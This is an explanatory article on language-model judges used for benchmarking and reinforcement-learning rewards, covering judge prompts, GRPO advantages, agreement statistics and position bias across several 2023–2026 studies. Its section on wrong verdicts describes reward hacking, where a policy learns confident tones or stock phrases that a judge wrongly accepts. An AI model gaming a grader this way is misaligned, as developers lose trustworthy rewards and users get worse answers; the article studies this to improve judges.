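# Language-model judges as a source of reward: agreement with experts, biases, and what training exploits

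## What is a language-model judge, and how does its verdict become a reward?

A language-model judge is a language model that grades the output of another language model. Some judges are general-purpose chat models following a written instruction, and others are fine-tuned (trained further on examples) only for grading. Developers use the grades mainly to compare finished models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, and to train models through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces many responses. Each response earns a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the policy to make high-reward responses more likely. When a judge supplies the reward, the policy learns to produce responses the judge accepts, which can include responses the judge accepts by mistake.

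### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's input is ordinary text: an instruction, the question, the response to grade and, in some cases, a correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of how such judges fail, print the template that they used with general-purpose models such as GPT-4o. Shortened, reworded and filled in with an invented question, it looks like this:

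> Decide whether the final answer in the solution matches the reference answer. Ignore differences of format. If the solution is unclear or incomplete, output NO. Output only YES or NO.
>
> Question: A train covers 150 km in two hours. What is its average speed?
>
> Solution: 150 / 2 = 75, so the train averages seventy-five kilometres an hour.
>
> Reference answer: 75 km/h

The right output here is YES. Zhao and colleagues write the judge as a function J(q, a\*, o) → {YES, NO}, where q is the question, a\* the reference answer and o the policy's response. A judge that decides only whether a final answer is correct is called a verifier, and the term also covers hand-written rules that do this. Some judges output more than YES or NO. Omni-Judge, a fine-tuned verifier for mathematics, produces a short report with the student's final answer, a TRUE or FALSE and a justification.

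Grading is reference-based when the prompt includes a correct answer and reference-free when it does not. A reference-free verdict depends on what the judge model can work out for itself. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, using GPT-4 to judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It did so in 6 trials when told to reason step by step, and in 3 when given a reference answer. In at least one of the failures, the wrong answers in the prompt misled GPT-4 on an elementary problem that it solved when shown the question alone. Twenty trials on a 2023 model are a small sample, but this failure suggests that a model able to solve a problem cannot always grade answers to it correctly.

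Judges also differ in how many responses they see at once. A pointwise judge scores one response by itself. In a typical prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 textbook, the judge writes out its reasoning before rating the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A pairwise judge sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows it. Zheng and colleagues note that pointwise scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. They also note that the number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of responses, since eight responses make 28 pairs.

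Finally, the judge can give one overall verdict or work through a rubric, a written list of criteria that it checks one by one. The judge prompt in *Grad2Reward* (2026) contains a conversation and a single rubric item, and the judge outputs true or false. Even a true-or-false item needs rules for interpreting it. If an item has several parts, all of them must hold, but a response doesn't have to mention the examples an item lists. If an item requires a warning about side effects of iron tablets "such as" nausea, vomiting and constipation, a response that mentions only cramps still passes. For essay grading, *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) gives each item a positive weight and has the judge mark it 0 or 1 independently of the others, and the weights and marks determine the reward. If the reward is the weighted share of items met, an essay that meets items of weight 3 and 2 but misses one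 of weight 5 earns 0.5.

### Why developers use judges

For arithmetic, a few lines of code can replace the judge by comparing the policy's final answer with the correct one. But the same quantity can be written in many ways, and a program that looks for "75 km/h" will reject "seventy-five kilometres an hour". Rule-based verifiers therefore reject some correct answers, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues give for the move to judges.

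An essay or a piece of medical advice has no final answer to check against. Older automatic measures such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words that a response shares with a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues found them of no use for open-ended questions, where two good responses may share few words. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add that even where automatic checks work, they capture only a narrow notion of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety and tone.

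People can grade all of this, but it is expensive. A training run that samples eight responses to each of 1,204 prompts needs 9,632 grades for one pass through the data, and a rubric multiplies that by the number of rubric items. A judge model can produce these grades during training. Developers accepted model judges in place of people partly because, in early results from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's preferences matched people's in over 80% of comparisons, about as often as people matched one another.

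### From Constitutional AI to current recipes

Developers first used language-model judges in training to replace human labellers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a separate reward model to their choices. The reward model assigns each response a number r, and the usual fitting rule sets the probability that response A beats response B to 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Developers then train the policy with r as its reward. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, kept this method but used no human labels for harmful content. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a model first criticized and rewrote its own responses using a short list of principles, the "constitution", and developers fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. An AI evaluator then chose between pairs of responses, and its choices replaced the human ones.

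*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared AI feedback with human feedback on summarization and on helpful and harmless dialogue, and found comparable results. It also introduced direct-RLAIF, which drops the reward model and takes the reward straight from an off-the-shelf language model during training. Direct-RLAIF did better than RLAIF with a separate reward model. In the same year, Zheng and colleagues gave the practice of using a language model as a judge its common name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in work on evaluating chatbots with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions.

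Several published training recipes now take their reward from a judge. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, prints the prompt it uses to judge responses to tasks that no program can check. The judge compares each response with a reference answer, but the prompt allows any valid variation to earn the full score.

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on rubrics derived from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge stayed frozen and had background material that the policy did not receive. The trained policy earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out rubrics and also improved on four reasoning benchmarks that did not come from those documents. The benchmark gains are more independent evidence than the held-out reward, because the policy was trained to raise that kind of score.

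*Rubricon* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and tested it on 500 others. The paper used machine-written rubrics for training and rubrics from experts for testing. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite graded both stages, so any habit of the trained model that this judge overrates could raise the test score too.

### From a verdict to a change in the model

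A single YES has no effect until the training software compares it with other verdicts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* and many similar projects, makes the comparison among responses to the same prompt. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the steps:

1. The policy produces a group of G responses to one prompt.
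2. The judge grades each response. With a YES-or-NO judge, the reward R is 1 for YES and 0 for NO.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean reward μ from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation s. The result is the response's advantage: Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / s.
4. Every token (word or piece of a word) in the response receives that same advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

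Two further terms limit how much the policy can change. One caps the size of each step, and the other penalizes distance from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage of training.

If the judge accepts one of eight responses, the mean reward is 0.125. The sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared differences by G − 1, is 0.354. The accepted response has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, about 2.5, and each of the other seven has −0.35. If the judge accepts six of the eight, the mean rises to 0.75 and each accepted response has an advantage of only 0.54.

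| Accepted, out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.354 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.463 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.535 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.750 | 0.463 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.354 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

Shen and colleagues divide by G instead of G − 1, which makes every advantage in the table about 7% larger (2.65 rather than 2.47, 0.58 rather than 0.54) and changes nothing else.

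A response therefore gains the largest advantage from a YES when few others in its group receive one. For the prompt as a whole, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with 0-or-1 rewards, the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation, so it is largest when the group splits evenly. When all eight verdicts agree, the standard deviation and every advantage are zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Bay and Yearick calculate from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

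Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward, so a small difference in rubric scores can produce a large advantage. Suppose seven essays score 0.70 and an eighth scores 0.75. The eighth essay's advantage is 2.47, the same as a single correct answer would get in a group with seven wrong ones. If the extra 0.05 came from a quirk of the judge rather than the writing, training reinforces whatever triggered the quirk as strongly as it would reinforce that correct answer.

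### When the verdict is wrong

A judge's verdict counts as wrong when it disagrees with the gold label, which is a trusted verdict on the same response. The gold label comes from an expert reader or an exact check and is hidden from the policy. It is different from the reference answer, which is part of the judge's prompt. A false positive is a response that the judge accepts but that is wrong according to the gold label, and a false negative is a correct response that the judge rejects.

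Either error distorts a benchmark score. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge accepts 5% of the wrong answers, the model scores 62% instead of 60%. The error doesn't change the model, and anyone who learns the error rate can correct the score.

When the same judge is used in training, the policy may face a problem that it cannot yet solve. An error-free judge would reject all eight responses, and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. A judge that accepts 5% of wrong responses, independently of one another, will accept at least one of the eight in about 34% of groups. Usually it accepts exactly one, which then has an advantage of 2.47, and every token of that wrong response becomes more likely. If the policy instead gets all eight right and the judge rejects one, that false negative gives a correct response an advantage of −2.47. The policy can often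 avoid false negatives by writing its answers in the form that the judge accepts, but it has no such incentive to avoid false positives.

The changed policy then generates the next batch of responses. If the wrong responses that the judge accepted shared a feature, such as a confident tone or a stock phrase, that feature is now more frequent, and the judge rewards it more often. Reward hacking is gaining reward through errors in the grading without doing the task better. Repeated application of the update rule is enough to produce it, even if the policy has no intention to exploit the judge.

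Liu and colleagues model the reward as u + e, where u is the true value of a response and e is the judge's grading error. Training favors responses with high rewards, and a reward can be high because the response is good or because the judge overrates it. A judge with a small average error may still greatly overrate some unusual kind of response, and training will tend to make the policy produce more responses of that kind. Testing the judge beforehand only partly helps, because the test responses come from an earlier policy, and the trained policy may write things that were rare or absent among them.

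Researchers disagree about how much error a training run can tolerate. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) claims in its subtitle that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards, but it also acknowledges that rubric rewards depend heavily on the quality of the model that checks them. The two positions may be compatible. Errors that fall at random on wrong responses have no common feature for the update to amplify, so they largely cancel over many groups, while errors that follow a pattern accumulate.

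## How often do judges agree with human experts?

In work published in 2026, language-model judges agree with humans on roughly 65% to 96% of items. Some of that variation comes from differences between judges and tasks. The rest comes from how researchers calculate agreement, because the same verdicts can produce a high or middling figure depending on the method.

### Agreement rate and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of items on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but a judge can score high without telling good answers from bad ones. If an expert accepts 90 of 100 answers, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the expert 90% of the time.

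Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected by chance if both raters gave each verdict as often as they do now but ignored the answers. p_e is the sum, over all possible verdicts, of the share of items that get that verdict from the judge times the share that get it from the expert. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree exactly as often as expected by chance.

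Suppose the judge and the expert each accept 90 of 100 answers and agree on 90. Then they accept the same 85 answers, reject the same 5, and each accept 5 that the other rejects. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each accepts 50 answers and they still agree on 90, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80.

The lower kappa in the first case reflects a real weakness. The judge accepted five of the ten answers that the expert rejected, so its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers that it accepts, is 50%. In the second case the judge accepted five of the 50 answers that the expert rejected, an FPR of 10%.

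Researchers often translate kappa into words. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 54 judges, uses a scale from 1977 on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These labels are conventions, and a developer can't infer from them how much disagreement a training run can tolerate.

Some researchers make the opposite complaint, that kappa is too harsh when nearly every item has the same label. Chance agreement is then close to 1, and a handful of disagreements can bring kappa close to zero. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) omits kappa for this reason. Two annotators checked whether the answers in each of 200 pairs were equivalent. They agreed on 184 pairs and labelled 183 of those equivalent. If the labels are reduced to "equivalent" and "not equivalent", kappa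 is between 0.07 and 0.10, depending on which annotator chose "equivalent" in each of the 16 disagreements.

The paper reports two alternatives. For a yes-or-no label, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa) fixes chance agreement at one half, so it equals 2p_o − 1, or 0.84 here. Gwet's AC1 instead sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items the two raters label yes, so chance agreement shrinks as the labels become more lopsided. The reported AC1 is 0.918.

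*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes an extreme case in which kappa is zero for every judge, however accurate. RewardBench is a set of response pairs with one preferred response in each, and its usual loading software always puts that response in position A. The human label is therefore "A" for every item, which makes the agreement expected by chance (p_e) equal to the observed agreement (p_o). After Norman and colleagues shuffled the positions, 21 judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

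PABAK and AC1 have a weakness of their own, which shows up with the judge that accepts everything. Each row below describes 100 answers.

| Verdicts | Agreement rate | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and judge each accept 50 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 10% |
| Expert and judge each accept 90 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Expert accepts 90, judge accepts all 100 | 90% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 100% |

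Zhao, Wang and Chen used PABAK and AC1 to check human annotators on a set made up almost entirely of one kind of item, and both measures suit that task. They are a poor guide to a judge whose verdicts become rewards. Such a judge must be able to reject wrong answers, but one that never rejects anything scores high on both measures when nearly all the answers are right. Separate error rates for right and wrong answers are more informative than any single coefficient.

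When judges give scores instead of verdicts, studies often report a correlation, which measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the expert's. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that always marks 0.3 points too low. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with human scores but a kappa of 0.45, and they conclude that correlation alone cannot validate a judge.

That conclusion holds for benchmark scores. In GRPO, a constant error of 0.3 points does less harm, because the software subtracts the group's mean reward, which includes the same error. Training depends on whether the judge correctly ranks several responses to the same prompt. A correlation calculated across many prompts doesn't measure this, because a judge can get a high correlation by recognizing which questions models usually get right.

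### Why agreement between people is the ceiling

Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how often a judge can agree with them. If two doctors give the same YES-or-NO verdict on 80% of answers, a judge can match only one of them on each remaining answer, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 90%.

Researchers usually treat the 80% agreement between doctors as the ceiling for a judge. A judge at that level agrees with a doctor as often as a second doctor would, so the agreement rate gives no reason to prefer the second doctor. But a judge can exceed 80%, because if each doctor makes occasional careless mistakes, a judge that makes fewer will agree with each doctor more often than the doctors agree with each other. Han and colleagues call such judges "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more consistent because they are more reliable or because they oversimplify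 hard cases.

The comparison works only if researchers measure both figures the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 medical studies, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. If a match with any expert counts as a success, each added expert makes the test easier. A developer who wants to know how often the judge's verdict would match the panel's needs the 51% figure.

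### From MT-Bench to current judges

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They used roughly 3,000 votes from people they describe as experts and another 3,000 from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and counted a tie if its verdict changed.

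Those votes record which answers people liked better. The questions in MT-Bench cover eight areas, from writing and role-play to mathematics. Arena users chose their own questions and were not selected for knowledge of the subject. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could predict which chatbot answer people would prefer, but it provides little evidence about whether a judge can grade a diagnosis as a doctor would, or notice an error that the voters missed.

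Norman and colleagues repeated the MT-Bench comparison in March and April 2026 as part of a much larger test. They collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges made by nine providers. All the judges used the same pairwise prompt, and the researchers switched off or limited built-in reasoning where they could, so the same models might behave differently when they reason first. The test used three benchmarks:

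- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons and human preference votes;
- JudgeBench, with 350 pairs in areas such as mathematics and coding, labeled for objective correctness;
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response.

The table gives the agreement rate and then kappa for seven of the judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% / 0.511 | 96.4% / 0.841 | 95.6% / 0.898 |
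| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% / 0.489 | 95.6% / 0.875 | 94.3% / 0.879 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% / 0.486 | 79.1% / 0.545 | 92.1% / 0.826 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% / 0.465 | 66.4% / 0.283 | 89.2% / 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% / 0.457 | 81.2% / 0.606 | 94.0% / 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% / 0.451 | 66.7% / 0.309 | 88.3% / 0.745 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.3% / 0.392 | 65.6% / 0.271 | 85.2% / 0.679 |

On MT-Bench, the agreement rate exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but if the benchmark's three labels (A, B and tie) are equally common, chance produces agreement on only a third of the items, which is too little to explain the gap. At that level of chance agreement, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement rate would give a kappa of 0.77, well above the reported 0.511.

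Ties are a more likely explanation, because the agreement rate leaves out every pair that the human called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Suppose people call 25 of 100 pairs a tie and the judge never does. If the judge picks the human favorite in 64 of the other 75 pairs, its agreement rate is 85% without the ties and 64% with them. Assuming that A and B win equally often, its kappa over all 100 pairs is 0.42, which is close to the kappa of most of the 21 judges. Much of the low kappa on MT-Bench may therefore come from disagreement over when two answers are equally good.

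Under the formula, balanced labels lower chance agreement, although the paper claims they raise it. In the worked example above, p_e was 0.82 with lopsided labels and 0.50 with balanced ones. In RewardBench, no human label is a tie and the positions are shuffled, so p_e is about one half. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% agreement should therefore give a kappa of about 0.91, and the reported value is 0.898.

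The paper's more useful finding is that MT-Bench does little to distinguish one judge from another. Across the 21 judges, kappa ranges from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2024 and March 2026, score 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are in the top four on all three benchmarks.

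The MT-Bench scores are probably so close together because the human votes conflict with one another, which limits how often any judge can agree with them. People agreed with each other on roughly 80% of these comparisons in 2023, and all 21 judges now agree with them on 79% to 85%. JudgeBench has objectively correct answers, so a stronger model can still do better on it. A developer therefore learns almost nothing from a judge's MT-Bench score about how well it grades correctness.

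Norman and colleagues also tested whether judges repeat their verdicts on the same items. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Yet its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.289, the third lowest. It also had the strongest position bias, a tendency to favor responses shown in a particular place. Across pairs shown in both orders, an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time, but Qwen 3 8B's split was about 69 to 31. Part of its consistency came from making the same mistake each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of this pattern, with a reliability of 0.988 and a split of about 62 to 38.

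On average, swapping the order of the two responses changed the verdict on 9.9% of pairs in MT-Bench and 17.3% in JudgeBench, which has harder items. For Llama 3.3 70B the share rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. The difference in length between the two responses had almost no correlation with the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge), although the researchers warn that they tested only one prompt.

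From these results the paper derives a minimum check for anyone who plans to use a judge:

1. Report kappa next to the agreement rate.
2. Show each pair in both orders and measure position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times, with stored responses switched off so that the judge really answers again.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 (a split no wider than 60 to 40) before calling the judge reliable.

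This list lacks a separate count of false positives, which matters when the judge will supply rewards. Two judges can have the same kappa even if one accepts too many bad answers and the other rejects too many good ones, and training pushes the policy to avoid only the wrongful rejections.

### Judging against a reference answer

Judges agree much more closely with people when they only have to compare a response with a known correct answer. Han and colleagues tested this on 1,994 responses to questions from six datasets, including technical support questions and questions about corporate documents. Three annotators graded each response as wrong, partly right or right. They were professionals with at least a bachelor's degree and relevant subject knowledge, and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot before the main task.

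Each of the 54 judges read the question, the reference answer and the response, and graded every item twice, with the two answers in different orders. The researchers averaged the two grades. They then calculated kappa between the judge and each of the three annotators, and compared the mean with the average kappa among the annotators, which was 0.801.

Of the 54 judges, 27 reached the top tier. To qualify, a judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average grade, which 36 judges achieved. Its kappa then had to be no more than one standard deviation below the human average, with the standard deviation calculated across pairs of annotators. Of the 27 top-tier judges, 23 had a kappa within one standard deviation of the human average, and four were more than one standard deviation above it.

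The count of 27 judges depends heavily on this cut-off. Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three values. If the limit is half a standard deviation, 18 judges qualify, and if it is 1.96 standard deviations, 33 do. The kappas are stronger evidence, and the highest are very close to the human figure. Mixtral 8x22B reached 0.813, Gemma 3 27B 0.812 and GPT-4.5 0.806. Larger models did not always score higher, as Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.790, below the much smaller Gemma model.

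Mixtral 8x22B led this ranking but came last of 21 on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.271. Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.786 in this ranking and 0.283 on JudgeBench. Besides lacking a reference answer, JudgeBench uses harder questions and asks judges to choose between two responses. Still, the contrast fits the earlier finding by Zheng and colleagues that a reference answer helped GPT-4 grade mathematics, since comparing a response with a reference answer takes less skill than working out the answer to a hard question.

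The human annotators also had the reference answer, so their figure of 0.801 measures how consistently educated people compare a response with a given text. Experts who had to decide for themselves what a good answer contains would probably agree less.

These results are encouraging for verifiers in reinforcement learning, which usually have a reference answer. But they apply only to the kinds of response tested, and a judge with a high kappa on ordinary answers may still accept a response that contains no answer.

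### Medicine, law and interface design

Medicine has the largest collection of comparisons with experts. Among the studies Li and colleagues reviewed, 13 reported rates of agreement between judge and expert, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 with a median of 0.83. Ten reported kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, with values from 0.59 to 0.88 and a median of 0.78. The two medians come from different sets of studies, so the gap between them doesn't show how much that correction matters. One study that used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge reported an agreement rate of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

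The nature of the task accounts for much of the range:

| Medical task | Judge | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines | Four models combined | 0.96 |
| Adequacy and safety of advice on lung cancer | GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek combined | 0.90 |
| Deciding whether one medical term is correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated | GPT-5.2 | 0.66 |

Agreement was also high, at 0.89, in a check of 13,290 separate factual claims in summaries of hospital stays. It was lower, at 0.73, for mental-health counseling, where the criteria depend more on personal judgment. The newest model in the table had the lowest agreement, so using a recent model as the judge does not make up for a task with fine distinctions. Li and colleagues suggest that combining several judges helps, but the evidence is weak because the combined judges in the table also had well-defined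 tasks.

Agreement can also fall sharply when the items change. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but only 0.24 when it checked concepts that the researchers had altered. A similar drop could occur during training as the policy's responses change.

The review's medians cover a mix of judges and studies. The most common judge was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which appeared in 34 of the 134 studies. The review also reports that judges of clinical document summaries did poorly at detecting redundancy and made-up facts. In some cases they agreed with the experts less than BERTScore did, an older automatic measure of how similar two texts are.

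*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing the judgments of Chinese appeal courts. DeepSeek-V3.2, the judge model, scored each draft from 0 to 5 on its verdict, facts, use of statutes and reasoning. Four legal experts then reviewed 50 randomly chosen cases.

Kappa between judge and experts was 0.452 on whether to affirm or reverse the earlier ruling. This is moderate agreement on the 1977 scale, though Yang and colleagues call it substantial. If affirmations and reversals were about equally common among the 50 cases, judge and experts gave the same verdict in about 73% of them. For the quality scores, the paper reports rank correlations, which measure how similarly judge and experts ranked the drafts. These were 0.770 for the verdict, 0.710 for reasoning, 0.630 for statutes and 0.453 for facts. The weak result for facts is a concern because the rubric asks the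 judge to check whether a draft takes account of new evidence, which can decide an appeal.

Fifty cases also leave a wide margin of error. With affirmations and reversals equally common, the 95% confidence interval for kappa, roughly the range of true values compatible with the sample, runs from about 0.2 to 0.7. The reported validation results don't include how well the four experts agreed with each other on these cases, so we can't tell how close 0.452 is to the agreement between experts.

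Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, used a language-model judge to decide whether suggested improvements to a website were useful. Three doctoral students who specialized in evaluating language models and had two to four years of experience on company engineering teams rated 43 suggestions after reviewing a recording of a simulated visit to the site. Their mean kappa with each other was 0.724. GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.48 with their majority vote, and the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.591.

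Chowdhury and colleagues take the annotators' mean agreement of 0.724 as the ceiling, which puts GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.591 at 82% of the human level. But when the annotators first rated the suggestions independently, their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.38. They then debated their disagreements and changed nine labels, which raised it to 0.72. The 0.724 almost certainly describes the ratings after that debate. Compared with the earlier 0.38, GPT-5.5's 0.591 would look better than human.

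Neither ceiling is obviously right. Discussion can correct careless errors, which makes the final labels a better standard for the judge. But people may also defer to a confident colleague, in which case the higher agreement partly reflects persuasion. Because the judge took no part in the discussion, a fair comparison would use the independent ratings to measure human agreement and the final labels to measure accuracy.

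Across these studies, "expert" can mean a legal specialist, a clinician, a professional with a degree, or an engineer who assesses web design. Comparing the studies cannot isolate the effect of expertise, because the tasks change along with the raters. The comparison does show that high agreement with one group does not predict high agreement with another, and that developers need labels from the people whose judgment the reward is supposed to represent.

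### Close answers and tuned prompts

Agreement also depends on how different the answers are. Zhao, Wang and Chen built pairs of responses that gave the same correct final answer to a question but explained it differently. In one set of 100 pairs, one response left out or weakened a necessary step in the evidence, and both annotators preferred the complete response in 91 pairs. In another set of 100, one response was slightly more specific, and both annotators preferred it in only one pair.

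The researchers then gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash increasingly strict prompts. The stricter ones told the judge to ignore citations and other matters of presentation. As the prompts became stricter, the judges began to declare ties on pairs from the first set, where people had seen a real difference. When one response was right and the other wrong, the judges still chose the right one at least 93.0% of the time.

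A test of clear-cut pairs would have missed this loss, because a judge could agree with experts on more than 90% of them and still be unable to rank two decent answers. The responses in a GRPO group are often similar, so the judge's performance on close comparisons strongly affects what the policy learns.

Rewording the prompt can also raise agreement. With its original prompt, GPT-5.4 in the website study approved 43% of the suggestions that the annotators had judged not useful (an FPR of 0.43). When Chowdhury and colleagues added a one-sentence request for more conservative verdicts, kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.48. Li and colleagues describe a similar case in medical education, where a judge called ExaminerGPT marked too generously until it was explicitly told to mark more strictly.

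Such gains are easy to overestimate when the sample is small. If chance agreement is about one half, a rise in kappa from 0.40 to 0.48 on 43 items means about two more matching verdicts. A developer who tries several wordings and keeps the best one will often find an improvement of that size by luck. If chance agreement is again about one half, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.591 is about 0.35 to 0.83, which includes the human figure of 0.724.

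A sounder procedure is to choose the prompt using one set of expert labels and measure agreement on another. The second set needs about 250 labeled items to estimate kappa to within 0.1, assuming the judge agrees with experts on 80% of items and chance agreement is 50%. That is roughly five times as many items as the legal and website studies used.

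## Do order, length and presentation change the verdict?

Order, length and presentation all change some verdicts, even with judges released in 2026. The size of each effect depends on the judge model and on how researchers measure the effect. The same model can look neutral in one test and strongly biased in another.

### Flips and position bias

A position flip occurs when a judge picks a different response after the two responses swap positions. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which this happens, and position bias is how far the flips favor one position over the other. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and flips on 20. If it picks the first position every time it flips, the first position gets 120 of the 200 verdicts, or 60%. If ten flips favor the first position and ten the second, each position gets 100 verdicts and the position bias is zero, although the flip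 rate is still 20%.

Early judges often changed their verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT as the judge and found that reordering alone could make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions. Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested judges on pairs of very similar answers, which they produced by having GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored the answer shown first. Claude-v1 was partly favoring the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2% and it leaned towards the answer shown second.

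A simpler test shows the judge the same response twice, so any verdict other than a tie must come from position. Zhao, Wang and Chen ran 1,200 such comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 400 with DeepSeek V4-Flash, and all 1,600 ended in ties. In *Judging the Judges*, a comparison of ways to reduce judge bias, Soumik (2026) measured a position bias of at most 0.04 for five judges on identical responses and concluded that position bias is now negligible.

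Identical responses can't support that conclusion, because recognizing a copy is easier than ignoring order. According to Zheng and colleagues, the 2023 judges also called identical answers a tie, but still changed their verdicts on many similar answers when the order was reversed. In Soumik's results on ordinary MT-Bench pairs, judging both orders produced extra ties. The number of extra ties implies that reversing the order changed roughly 9% to 18% of the verdicts that had named a winner.

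Recent studies disagree about which way particular judges lean:

- **Claude Haiku 4.5** had a modest position bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench in the tests by Norman and colleagues. But *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, found 908 on which its verdict depended on order. It chose the second place both times in 794 of them, and the first place both times in one.
- **GPT-4o-mini** also favored the second place in *BayesJudge*, by 273 pairs to 27. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the answer shown first won on 21 of 29 questions. That count reflects position only if the better answers were evenly spread between the two places.
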